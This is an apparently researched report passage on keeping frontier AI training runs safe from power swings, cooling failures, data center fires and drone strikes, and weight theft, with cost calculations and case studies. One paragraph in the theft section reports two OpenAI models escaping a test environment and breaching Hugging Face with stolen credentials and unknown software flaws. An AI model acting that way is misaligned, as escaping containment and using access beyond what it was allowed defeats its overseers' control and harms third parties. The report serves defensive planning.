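The frequency of a training job's power swings can be more dangerous than their size. Generators and long power lines have natural frequencies at which small, repeated disturbances build into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues found that the power swings in a real training job were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Long transmission lines resonate below 1 cycle per second, and neighboring generators can oscillate against one another at 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines resonate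 from about 7 cycles per second upward, and a sustained disturbance at those frequencies could crack them. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern grid with a driving force of about 200 MW, and they ended only when operators took the unit out of service. That event did no serious damage, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could produce a considerably greater driving force.

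Stops and restarts also cause swings in power demand. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes, as Meta estimates, a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs would stall 80 times a day. Each stall could cut the load on the grid by tens of megawatts and then restore it. NVIDIA says power plants can take one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

- Software can give the GPUs extra calculations whenever their power drops. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5 percent, but it wastes energy, and a crash in the filler program can bring down the training run.
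- The GPU can enforce a minimum power level and a maximum rate of change. In a simulation based on a recorded training job, a floor at 90 percent of rated power raised energy use by 10.5 percent.
- Batteries or capacitors in each rack can charge while the chips communicate and discharge while they compute. This wastes little energy but requires more equipment.

The GPU's own controls still leave a swing of at least 20 percent of its rated power. If a utility allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW, the operator would need one of the other methods as well. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs, and adding a monitoring system that slows the job when it detects a dangerous oscillation, or disconnects part of the site if that fails. Such a disconnection is another site-wide interruption for the lab, which should know in advance what triggers one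 and how much warning its software will receive.

Someone might also cause power swings deliberately. Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) argue in *Bit2Watt* that a paying customer of a shared data center could destabilize its power supply by varying the work on rented GPUs, without breaking into anything. They tested parts of the idea on real GPUs and solar equipment, but their most alarming figures come from a worst-case model of a small 1 MW power system that relies almost entirely on sources such as solar panels, with all the chips acting in unison. The danger is probably greater at a shared site with its own small grid than at a cluster reserved for one lab. Ji and colleagues note that ordinary monitoring records such fast fluctuations poorly. An operator that sees unexplained power trouble should compare the times with its job records before blaming the utility.

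### Keeping the run going or stopping it cleanly

An operator can prepare to keep training through an outage, or it can prepare to save the run and stop. The energy needed differs enormously. For a cluster that draws 100 MW:

| Aim | Time on stored energy | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the longest voltage dip of July 2024 | 66 milliseconds | 1.8 kilowatt-hours |
| Finish a 20-second step and save to local drives | 1 minute | 1.7 megawatt-hours (MWh) |
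| Stop in good order, with a margin | 5 minutes | 8.3 MWh |
| Keep training | 24 hours | 2,400 MWh |

The first figure is very small, although the equipment must still deliver the full 100 MW for that instant. The figure for an orderly stop is more than the stop needs, because the GPUs draw much less power once they stop computing. Five minutes also gives the operator time to see whether the grid recovers, in which case the stop would be unnecessary.

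Training through a day-long outage takes almost 300 times as much energy as the orderly stop, so in practice it requires generators. If a diesel generator yields about 4 kilowatt-hours per liter of fuel, a 100 MW site would burn 600,000 liters a day, and trucks would have to keep delivering fuel during the emergency that cut the power. Gas turbines avoid the deliveries but depend on a pipeline, and the case for using them as backup is strongest at sites that already have them. Ghosh and colleagues propose that sites which run on their own gas plants while waiting for a grid connection should keep some of the turbines as backup once connected. Together with batteries and solar panels, these could supply the site while it is cut off from the grid.

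Microsoft's decision to leave out generators and UPS applies only to the GPUs at its Atlanta site. It doesn't imply that the storage and network equipment there, or the Wisconsin site, lacks backup power.

The cost of idle chips supports Microsoft's choice not to install a full set of backup generators. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the site cost $24.1 billion and can supply 636 MW to its computers. Spread over five years, the $24.1 billion comes to about $13 million a day. If backup generators cost $1 million per megawatt, a round number for illustration, a full set would cost as much as 48 days of idleness. At 99.99 percent availability, the site would be expected to lose power for only about 4.4 hours over the five years.

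Availability figures can understate the risk to a training run because they measure total time without power, however many interruptions there are. The six dips of July 2024 lasted about a third of a second in total, so thousands of such sequences could occur within a yearly allowance of 53 minutes. Yet a server's power supply typically bridges only about 20 milliseconds, and a single dip could stop the run. With a checkpoint every 33 minutes, the run would lose 16.5 minutes of work on average. If the restart then took 3.3 hours, the median for manual restarts on the Lablup cluster, each dip would waste about $2 million of computing time at Atlanta. Ten dips a year would cost more than the outages implied by the availability rating. Microsoft has installed energy storage at Atlanta to smooth out power swings, and this could also cover dips if its engineers designed it to.

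A sensible compromise for a training site would be to store enough energy to keep running through a brief dip in power and stop cleanly in a longer outage, with generators only for the small loads that must never lose power. A lab has more reason to pay for full backup if it faces a fixed deadline or cannot find an alternate site.

### Attacks on the supply and failures of cooling

The first response to a power cut is the same whether the cause was an accident or sabotage, but after an attack the police may delay the repair crews, and the attackers may return. In January 2026 arsonists burned high-voltage cables in Berlin and left tens of thousands of homes without electricity, some of them for days. The cables ran side by side across a bridge, so one fire cut them all. A compute operator with two grid connections should trace both back to their substations, because lines that share a bridge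 or a trench can fail together.

Cooling can fail during a power outage or on its own. NERC's review of the 2024 event notes that cooling equipment is sensitive to voltage dips. A dip could therefore shut down a site's chillers, which may need several minutes to restart, while its chips keep running on batteries.

Modern racks leave little time to respond when cooling fails. At 140 kilowatts, a Fairwater rack heats 100 liters of water by 10 degrees Celsius in 30 seconds. A 100 MW site would need about 700 cubic meters of cold water in reserve for five minutes of cooling without its chillers. The pumps need backup power too, since without them only the small amount of water already next to the chips is useful. If the pumps stop, the software should cut the computing load at once, before the chips overheat and shut themselves down.

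The best-known recent cooling failure was at an ordinary data center, a CyrusOne facility near Chicago. It stopped trading on CME Group's futures exchange for about ten hours on November 28, 2025. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because it expected a short outage. A lab with a backup site could easily make the same mistake, since each new repair estimate makes it tempting to wait longer.

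### The response from seconds to days

People can't react usefully in the first seconds of a power disturbance, so the equipment has to respond automatically. Stored energy keeps the chips running while the power controls warn the training software directly. If the voltage doesn't recover within a few seconds, the software finishes or abandons the current step, then writes the training state to drives, since copies in memory would be lost. The GPUs should then reduce their power demand gradually, so that a sudden drop doesn't further disturb the grid.

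Within minutes, the operator needs to know whether the fault is on the grid or inside the site. If the grid is healthy, the designated person can reconnect and the run can continue. Otherwise, staff shut down the chips but keep power on for the pumps, storage system, door locks and cameras. A thief could exploit an outage that unlocks doors or disables cameras. Someone calls the grid operator on a line that both sides have tested, and someone else secures the power and access logs in case the cause was deliberate.

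Over the following hours, the lab has to decide whether to move the run. Suppose the alternate site works at half speed, moving there takes *M* hours and moving back stops the run for *R* hours. If the outage lasts *D* hours, the alternate site completes (*D* − *M*)/2 hours' worth of normal work before the main site is ready. Moving pays if this exceeds *R*, that is, if

*D* > *M* + 2*R*

If moving the run takes 12 hours and returning it takes 3, the outage must last more than 18 hours for the move to be worthwhile. Nobody will know the outage's length, *D*, at the start, so the plan should set a time at which the lab moves the run unless the utility has given a firm repair date. The lab can start copying the checkpoint to the alternate site immediately, since little is wasted if the power returns.

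An outage of several days usually means that equipment is damaged, and a replacement transformer can take much longer to arrive. When power returns, the operator should start the cooling first and check it for leaks, then bring the computers back in groups. NERC recommends that grid companies agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. At 5 MW per minute, a 100 MW site needs 20 minutes to return to full load. Some machines will probably fail because of the shutdown, so the operator should test all of them and have spares ready. The lab then loads the last complete checkpoint, repeats some steps recorded before the outage, and compares the new results with the recorded ones. It should keep the older checkpoints until the results match.

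## Data centers burned or bombed: what was lost and what was recovered

Between September 2025 and October 2026, fires and drone strikes shut down large data centers in South Korea, the Gulf and Russia, and some of their data was permanently lost. Most of these sites provided cloud storage and computing to banks, shops, ministries and other customers. As far as is publicly known, only one operator, the Russian internet company Yandex, kept machines for training AI models at the damaged sites, and those machines were small by current standards. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a frontier training run would fare in such a disaster, but better evidence about buildings, storage and backups, which training runs depend on as much as banks do.

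### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides each of its regions into availability zones. Each zone is a group of one or more data centers, far enough from the others that a fire or power failure in one zone should leave the rest running. The United Arab Emirates region had three zones. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a drone strike started a fire at a data center in one of them. AWS's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a series of updates in its public fault log, records that the fire department shut off the building's power, including its backup generators. AWS had to wait for permission to switch anything back on.

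For the first five hours, AWS told customers only that there was a local power problem. It first mentioned drones about 36 hours after the strike. A lab renting space there might have spent that time following its plan for a power cut when it should have been copying its data out of the country.

At first, AWS kept the region running by sending traffic to the other two zones. S3, its main storage service, worked normally because it can survive the loss of one zone. Computers in the remaining zones became harder to get as displaced customers looked for replacements. About 17 hours after the first strike, a second zone lost power. S3 began to fail across the region, customers could not start new machines there, and the console they use to manage their accounts stopped working properly.

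By March 3, S3 customers could save new files and read them back, but files from before the attack remained unreliable, and AWS expected full access to them only after repairing the buildings. A lab that had relied on the region's three zones to protect its checkpoints might have been unable to resume training, even though it could save new files.

The strikes damaged structures and power equipment, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. On March 2, AWS expected repairs to take at least a day. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that on September 15 AWS said it could not restore anything stored only in the first UAE zone to fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, by then AWS also considered the third UAE zone, which had kept working in early March, affected. AWS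 gave no date for the region's return.

The outcome was worse in Bahrain, where a drone that struck near one facility in March damaged one zone and a second zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. AWS has since given up on recovering data held only in Bahrain. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel, quotes the company as saying that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. Most customers had already left, because AWS had been advising them to move since March.

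Customers had 17 hours of warning in the UAE and several weeks in Bahrain, during which they could still copy data that the first strike had spared. A contingency plan should make the loss of one zone a trigger for copying everything important out of the region, whatever the repair estimate. March's estimate of "at least a day" was a poor guide to what followed.

### Yandex's sites in Russia

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three Yandex data centers in four nights: Sasovo on October 8, Kaluga on October 9 and Vladimir on October 11. Some accounts give a different order. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, which draws on the Russian science publication T-Invariant, puts Kaluga first, Sasovo second and Vladimir on October 10. Yandex's notices from those days confirm the order Sasovo, Kaluga, Vladimir. The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex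 data centers in two days* reports that the company's status page listed the cloud zone at Sasovo as unavailable on October 8, and that its press service announced the damage at Kaluga as the second strike. The status page recorded the shutdown at Vladimir on October 11, according to 72news.ru's *Яндекс сообщил о последствиях удара дрона по дата-центру во Владимире* (2026).

The three towns lie roughly 220 to 370 kilometers apart. An ordinary fire or flood would be very unlikely to reach all of them, but the distance gave little protection against long-range drones. After the Vladimir strike, two of Yandex's cloud zones were down and two were working. Most customer databases spread over several zones switched over successfully, though some became read-only or stopped. Customers could read stored files but could not count on saving new ones, the reverse of the problem in the UAE. UA.News,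 citing the news site The Bell, quotes a source familiar with Yandex's systems as saying that losing one data center need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three can endanger the core services.

Two of the three sites also housed Yandex's supercomputers for AI training, with Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. Yandex's *Supercomputers* lists 1,592 NVIDIA A100 GPUs in Chervonenkis. ICT.Moscow's *Lyapunov* (2021) lists 1,096 in Lyapunov, and ICT.Moscow's *Galushkin* (2021) lists 1,088 in Galushkin. The total of 3,776 is less than 4 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the A100 dates from 2020.

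T-Invariant reported that all three supercomputers were out of action, but Yandex says the strikes did not damage them. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026), which summarizes T-Invariant's investigation, the cooling system drew soot and other combustion products into the server racks, causing widespread short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing damaged chips could take years because of sanctions. Yandex says it has moved the machines to new sites, and UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks* quotes the company as saying it will keep using them to train language models.

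Neither account has been independently confirmed. Yandex's data centers cool their servers with outside air, according to its *energy efficiency* page, so soot could have entered as T-Invariant describes, but that doesn't prove it reached the supercomputers or ruined them. Yandex has an obvious interest in reassuring customers. Both accounts may also be partly true, since a company could call a sooty server undamaged if it expected to clean it. In either case, the machines stopped working for some time, and according to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), Yandex gave no date for restarting them. There is no public information about what happened to any training runs or checkpoints on them.

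A compute operator can prepare for smoke whichever account is true. A site that cools its servers with outside air needs dampers that close when they detect smoke, and software that stops the chips when the dampers close. Servers that have been near a fire should pass a full set of tests before they rejoin a run, because contamination might leave them working but unreliable.

Yandex restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and wrote off the other 2.84 percent, which it blamed on ruined equipment and on customers who had made no backups. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A customer whose only copy was in the lost 2.84 percent may have lost everything. Yandex has since opened another zone and switched on backups by default for new virtual machines, though TechRadar's *Yandex users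 may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* (2026) notes that customers can still turn them off.

### The fire in Daejeon

An accidental fire disabled a South Korean government data center in Daejeon on the evening of September 26, 2025. Workers were moving the UPS's lithium-ion batteries away from the servers when one caught fire. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put it out. The fire destroyed 96 of the government's computer systems, and hundreds more stopped when staff shut down the rest of the center. The government first counted 647 systems out of action and later corrected the figure to 709. Two weeks after the fire, only about a third of them were running again.

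The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online drive where civil servants kept their work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no external backup because, officials said, its large, slow storage system made one impractical. The volume alone did not rule out a backup, since 858 terabytes would take 19 hours to send at 100 gigabits per second. Slow disks might have stretched the first copy to days or weeks, but later backups would have needed to send only the files that had changed.

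Most of the other systems had backups, and their data survived. Their users still had to wait, because few had standby servers at another site ready to take over.

A training site that puts batteries in its racks to ride through voltage dips creates a fire hazard close to its most expensive machines. The site can reduce the danger by putting fire-resistant walls between the batteries and the chips, or by using capacitors instead of batteries if it needs to store only a little energy. It should also finish any battery replacement before a training run begins.

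### What an off-site copy costs and saves

Backups decided who recovered in all three cases, and a backup of a training run is cheap. Take a model with one trillion parameters. In a common arrangement, the checkpoint holds each parameter twice, once in 2 bytes for fast computation and once in 4 bytes for accuracy, along with two running averages of 4 bytes each for the optimizer. That comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes in all. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the transfer takes

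14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 1,120 seconds

or about 19 minutes.

Suppose the run uses 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each, or $4.8 million a day. A daily off-site copy limits the loss to about one day's computing. With no copy, a fire on day 60 destroys $288 million of work. The table also includes the 19 minutes when the newest copy is still being transferred and can't be used.

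| Off-site copy | Most work lost | Cost of repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, one transfer after another | 37 minutes | $0.12 million |
| Every hour | 1 hour 19 minutes | $0.26 million |
| Every 6 hours | 6 hours 19 minutes | $1.26 million |
| Every day | 24 hours 19 minutes | $4.86 million |
| None, site lost on day 60 | 60 days | $288 million |

The copies cost very little. If the operator charges 5 cents per gigabyte to send data out, each copy costs $700, or $42,000 for 60 daily copies. If storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping the last 30 copies for two months adds at most $17,000. A disaster that is equally likely on any of the 60 days would destroy $144 million of work on average. The copies therefore pay for themselves if the chance of losing the site during the run is greater than about 1 in 2,400. Nobody can estimate that chance well, but the copies cost so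 little that a rough estimate is enough. Keeping 30 days of copies would also help after silent corruption, if the lab can tell which ones are clean.

Security may cost more than storage, because the lab has to guard the model in a second place. Some defenses against theft limit how fast data can leave a site. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the 14 terabytes would take 31 hours, so a daily copy would be impossible. With continuous copying, the worst loss would rise to 62 hours, or $12.4 million, which is still far better than having no copy. The security and recovery teams should agree on the limit before the run.

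How far away a backup copy must be depends on the danger. Another building is enough for a battery fire, and another grid region for a blackout. In a war, the copy should be beyond the range of the enemy's weapons. Iran damaged AWS sites in two countries within days, and AWS advised its UAE customers to restore their backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Cables can also fail in a war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October 2026 Iran's security chief named undersea cables as possible targets alongside data centers. If the network were down, a courier could carry an encrypted copy, since fourteen terabytes fit on a few ordinary drives.

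A checkpoint is useless without the training code, software settings and decryption keys, so the lab should keep these off-site as well, with the keys stored apart from the checkpoints they unlock. It also needs an off-site copy of the training data, which it can send once, before the run starts. Fifty trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads), stored at 4 bytes each, take up 200 terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send at 100 gigabits per second. Images and video would take much longer.

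### Finding other machines

The lab can then load its checkpoint once it has replacement machines. These were easier to find for most cloud customers, who needed only a small part of another data center. After the second strike on Yandex, three rival cloud companies agreed to take in its customers' data. A training run on 100,000 accelerators needs most or all of a very large site, and the companies that own such sites are probably using them.

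Yandex could move its three supercomputers because they were small, with 472 servers in total drawing about 1.2 megawatts. At the density of Microsoft's Fairwater sites, 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks and draw 194 megawatts. Even if every rack survived, the operator would need a new building that already had that much power and a liquid cooling system.

Waiting for the original site to reopen is also a poor option. More than six months after the strikes, AWS could give no date for its UAE region, and it promised its next update on Bahrain only for early 2027. A smaller alternate site is often better than a long repair. Let *W* be the days of work left at full speed, *f* the alternate site's speed as a fraction of the original's, *M* the days needed to move the run, and *B* the days until the original site reopens. The alternate site finishes after *M* + *W*/*f* days and the rebuilt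 one after *B* + *W*. The move is therefore quicker if

*B* > *M* + *W*(1/*f* − 1)

If a training run has 30 days of work left and takes two weeks to move, moving it to a site with a quarter of the capacity finishes it sooner than waiting for repairs if the repairs would take more than 104 days. For a site with a tenth of the capacity, the threshold is 284 days. Facing a delay that long, the lab might prefer to abandon the model and start a newer one elsewhere.

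Keeping an idle cluster of equal size in reserve would double the cost of the run. At $2 an hour per accelerator, reserving 100,000 of them for 90 days costs $432 million, more than the value of the computing that a lab with no off-site copy would lose in a fire on day 60. An idle reserve makes sense only if a few months' delay would cost the lab hundreds of millions of dollars and is likely enough to insure against. Most labs would do better with an agreement, made before the run, that lets them displace less urgent work from another cluster. After the strike in the UAE, AWS customers were competing for the remaining machines within hours.

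**Chips that serve users.** AI companies also run many accelerators for inference, the use of finished models to answer requests. Yandex already moves some of these to training every day. According to CNews, Valery Stromov, who heads Yandex's Alisa assistant business, told Forbes that traffic at night is about a tenth of its peak, and that an automatic system then temporarily moves some of the servers to training. He didn't say how large a training job those servers could handle.

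Using inference chips only at night would be too slow to finish a frontier run. If a lab had 100,000 accelerators serving users and could free half of them for eight hours a night, it would gain 400,000 accelerator-hours a day. The original run used 2.4 million a day, so 30 days of remaining work would take 180 days. Using half of the chips around the clock would cut that to 60 days, but customers would face slower service or tighter limits. A senior manager should decide beforehand how much service the company would sacrifice.

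A serving cluster may also lack the fast network that training needs, because answering a request takes at most a few dozen linked chips. If its chips are of a different make or generation from the training cluster's, engineers may need to convert the checkpoint and adapt the code, which could take weeks. The lab can find these problems in advance by loading a checkpoint on the serving cluster and training for a few hundred steps.

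A lab that splits a training run across two sites from the start still has part of the computing capacity it needs if one site burns. However, the sites must exchange a lot of data during training. If each site holds a full copy of the one-trillion-parameter model and sends its corrections at 2 bytes per parameter, 2 terabytes must travel in each direction at every step. A 20-second step would require a connection of at least 800 gigabits per second each way. Companies with their own fiber networks can build such connections, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 in more than one data center.

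Methods that exchange updates less often need much less bandwidth. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. With one exchange every 100 steps, the same traffic averages 8 gigabits per second. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on machines spread across three continents. The machines spent 83 to 96 percent of their time computing. Google DeepMind has used its later design, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. A trillion-parameter model is more than 80 times larger, so a lab would have to test whether less frequent exchanges harm the model at that scale before relying on the method.

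If the method works, it protects very well against the loss of a site. With an exchange every 100 steps, the surviving site has a copy of the model that includes all but the last 33 minutes of the other's work, and it can continue at half speed without moving anything. Splitting the run makes partial losses more likely. If each site has a 1 percent chance of destruction during the run, the chance of losing at least one is about 2 percent. The chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, assuming the two losses are independent, which they were not for Yandex.

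### Dispersal and hardening

After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began to reconsider a much larger project, the UAE-US AI Campus, which was planned as a single site of 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. It will now probably become a network of data centers across the country, according to four of the six people who spoke to Reuters for The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The authorities are also considering air defenses and underground buildings. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* also lists blast-resistant concrete, electronic jamming, and extra backup power and cooling as possible measures. Facilities that handle highly sensitive data, including military information, might go underground or inside mountains.

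Reuters relied on anonymous sources and could not establish how close the government was to a new plan or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned and the details were under continuous review. Construction of the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to continue. Reuters' sources said the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked in the war.

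Dispersed sites could still support frontier training. Splitting the 5-gigawatt campus into ten equal sites would give each 500 megawatts, not far below the 636 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's site in Atlanta. Each could host a large run on its own, and a lab could resume at another site if it had an off-site copy and an agreement to displace other work. A single strike would destroy less, and an attacker would need more weapons to stop everything. But Yandex's sites were already hundreds of kilometers apart. In a country as small as the UAE, every site would remain within range of the same drones, so the off-site copy should still be kept abroad.

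Secrecy is unlikely to protect a data center much. Before the strike on Kaluga, the city administration had published documents about the site's first phase, and Russia's grid operator had announced the site's connection and its maximum demand of 49 megawatts. Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the location of Stargate UAE.

Building underground protects the chips better than it protects their power and cooling. A 500-megawatt site has to bring in as much power as a large power station produces and get rid of nearly all of it as heat, so some of its power lines, substations and cooling equipment will probably stay on the surface. The governor of the Vladimir region said that two substations shut down after the strike there, according to UA.News' *Drones attacked Yandex's third data center in Russia*. If a drone destroys the transformers above a buried hall,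 the training run stops as it would in an ordinary building. However, the accelerators and checkpoints should survive, and the operator can resume once it has replaced the equipment outside. Even for an underground site, it is therefore sensible to keep spare transformers and pumps, stored away from the units they would replace.

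## Theft of weights and research secrets: threat studies and known cases

The danger of theft is harder to judge than the danger of fire, because a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place and the lab may never notice. Planners therefore rely heavily on studies in which security experts estimate what different attackers could do.

### Expert estimates of the threat

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organization RAND, is the best known of these studies. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, ranging from cracked passwords and bribed employees to a military takeover of the site. The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of its use in a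 real attack, if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely.

The researchers also divided attackers into five classes by their resources. With the experts' help, they scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each vector against a technology company with basic security. They then defined five security levels based on the protection a site would need against each class.

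| Level | Attackers the site should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Eight of the attack vectors were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so to go beyond SL3, a site has to defend against methods it could previously ignore.

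The scores cannot show how likely a particular lab is to lose its model. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a rough center of opinion, not a calculated average. Each score also covers only a single attempt, and the scores don't estimate how many attempts a lab should expect. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success.

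The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, tampering by suppliers, the recruitment of staff and the abilities of states. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers a frontier lab has most reason to fear. RAND warns that the scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

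A planner can still use RAND's list of attack vectors to look for gaps. It includes less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate vector, which applies directly to off-site checkpoints. But RAND left the response to a theft out of the study, so a lab has to work that out itself.

### Secrets small enough to remember

Labs also have secrets much smaller than a model, such as the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these secrets. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, advances of this kind halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival one year behind could steal that year's insights and train an equally good model with almost two thirds less computing.

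The study lists 44 attack vectors. Its experts judged that even the weakest attackers could easily recruit insiders or exploit weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures. An employee can also accidentally reveal an important technique in a conversation or conference talk. The main defense is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what they need for their work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, parallel to those for weights. The first two are ordinary good practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. At the top two, a lab would have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication, and might need government help with vetting. Because these restrictions would slow research, a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Before a training run, it should at least write down which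 few insights matter most and who knows them, so that it can assess the damage quickly if one of those people leaves for a rival or an intruder reads their files.

### How secure the labs are

Labs do not publish their security levels. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. A few might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which works with the labs' security staff, so the estimate is informed. But it is one person's estimate from May 2025, and the labs may have improved since. If the estimate was right, the typical lab at that time could not expect to keep out a determined state.

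### Known cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. They eventually counted more than 1,000 files, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages. The documents described Google's chips and the software that lets thousands of them train a model together.

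While still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document in which Zhisuan proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make it look like he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

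In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (The Indian Express, *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company*, 2026). The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because he found too little evidence that Ding, when he copied the files, had known or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts.

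Both sides are appealing. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts restored, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction. On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese firms. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

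OpenAI's best-known breach took place in 2023 and never reached a court. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, describes it as significant. OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. A company is poorly placed to make that judgment, since a state may employ people who look like ordinary criminals. Even a thief who acts alone may sell what he has taken.

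RAND counts one irreversible leak, and arguably a second, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). This was not a theft of frontier weights, but a lab should expect thieves to use AI systems with similar skills.

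The public record of thefts is short, partly because the most skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. A lab that does discover a theft may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, and IAPS notes that most AI companies had no duty to report incidents at the time of its report. Ding's case became public because prosecutors brought charges. The short record is therefore weak evidence that frontier weights are safe.

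### What to do after a theft

Unlike an outage, the theft of a model has no clear end, because a lab can never be sure it has recovered every copy. The thief also avoids nearly all of the model's cost. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Thiergart notes that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training too.

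The response therefore has to stop further losses and limit what the thief can do with the copy. Before the training run starts, the lab should decide who may cut the site's network connections, how long it will keep logs, when it will tell the government, and what would make it pause the run.

The security officer on duty should be able to cut all outbound connections without asking anyone. At 1 gigabit per second, an attacker could copy 75 gigabytes, almost 4 percent of a 2-terabyte model, during ten minutes spent looking for a manager. The accelerators can keep computing after the cut because they exchange data within the site, although a run split across two sites would stall. Remote engineers lose access and off-site copying stops, so the lab needs people in the building who can look after the run.

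Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while to learn how he got in. This is too risky on a fast connection. If the site can send out only 1 megabit per second, the intruder can take at most 450 megabytes in an hour, or about 0.02 percent of the model. That loss may be acceptable, unless the intruder is after research documents.

To preserve evidence of an intrusion, staff should copy the memory of each affected machine before anyone restarts it, and save the logs where the intruder cannot alter them. The recovery software that keeps training runs going may restart or replace a suspicious machine within minutes, before staff have copied its memory. Operators need a setting that instead isolates the machine and brings in a spare.

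Investigators should also have their tools ready before an incident. Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, in its investigation because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions investigators need to ask. Facilities should keep logs for at least two years. Ding left Google 19 months after his first upload, and by then logs kept for only 90 days would have shown none of his uploads.

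Network records put an upper limit on how much data an intruder could have sent out. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) observes, if only 10 gigabytes have left a data center, no thief can have taken more than that over the network. To work out what was stolen, investigators can compare the volume of outgoing data with the list of files the intruder opened.

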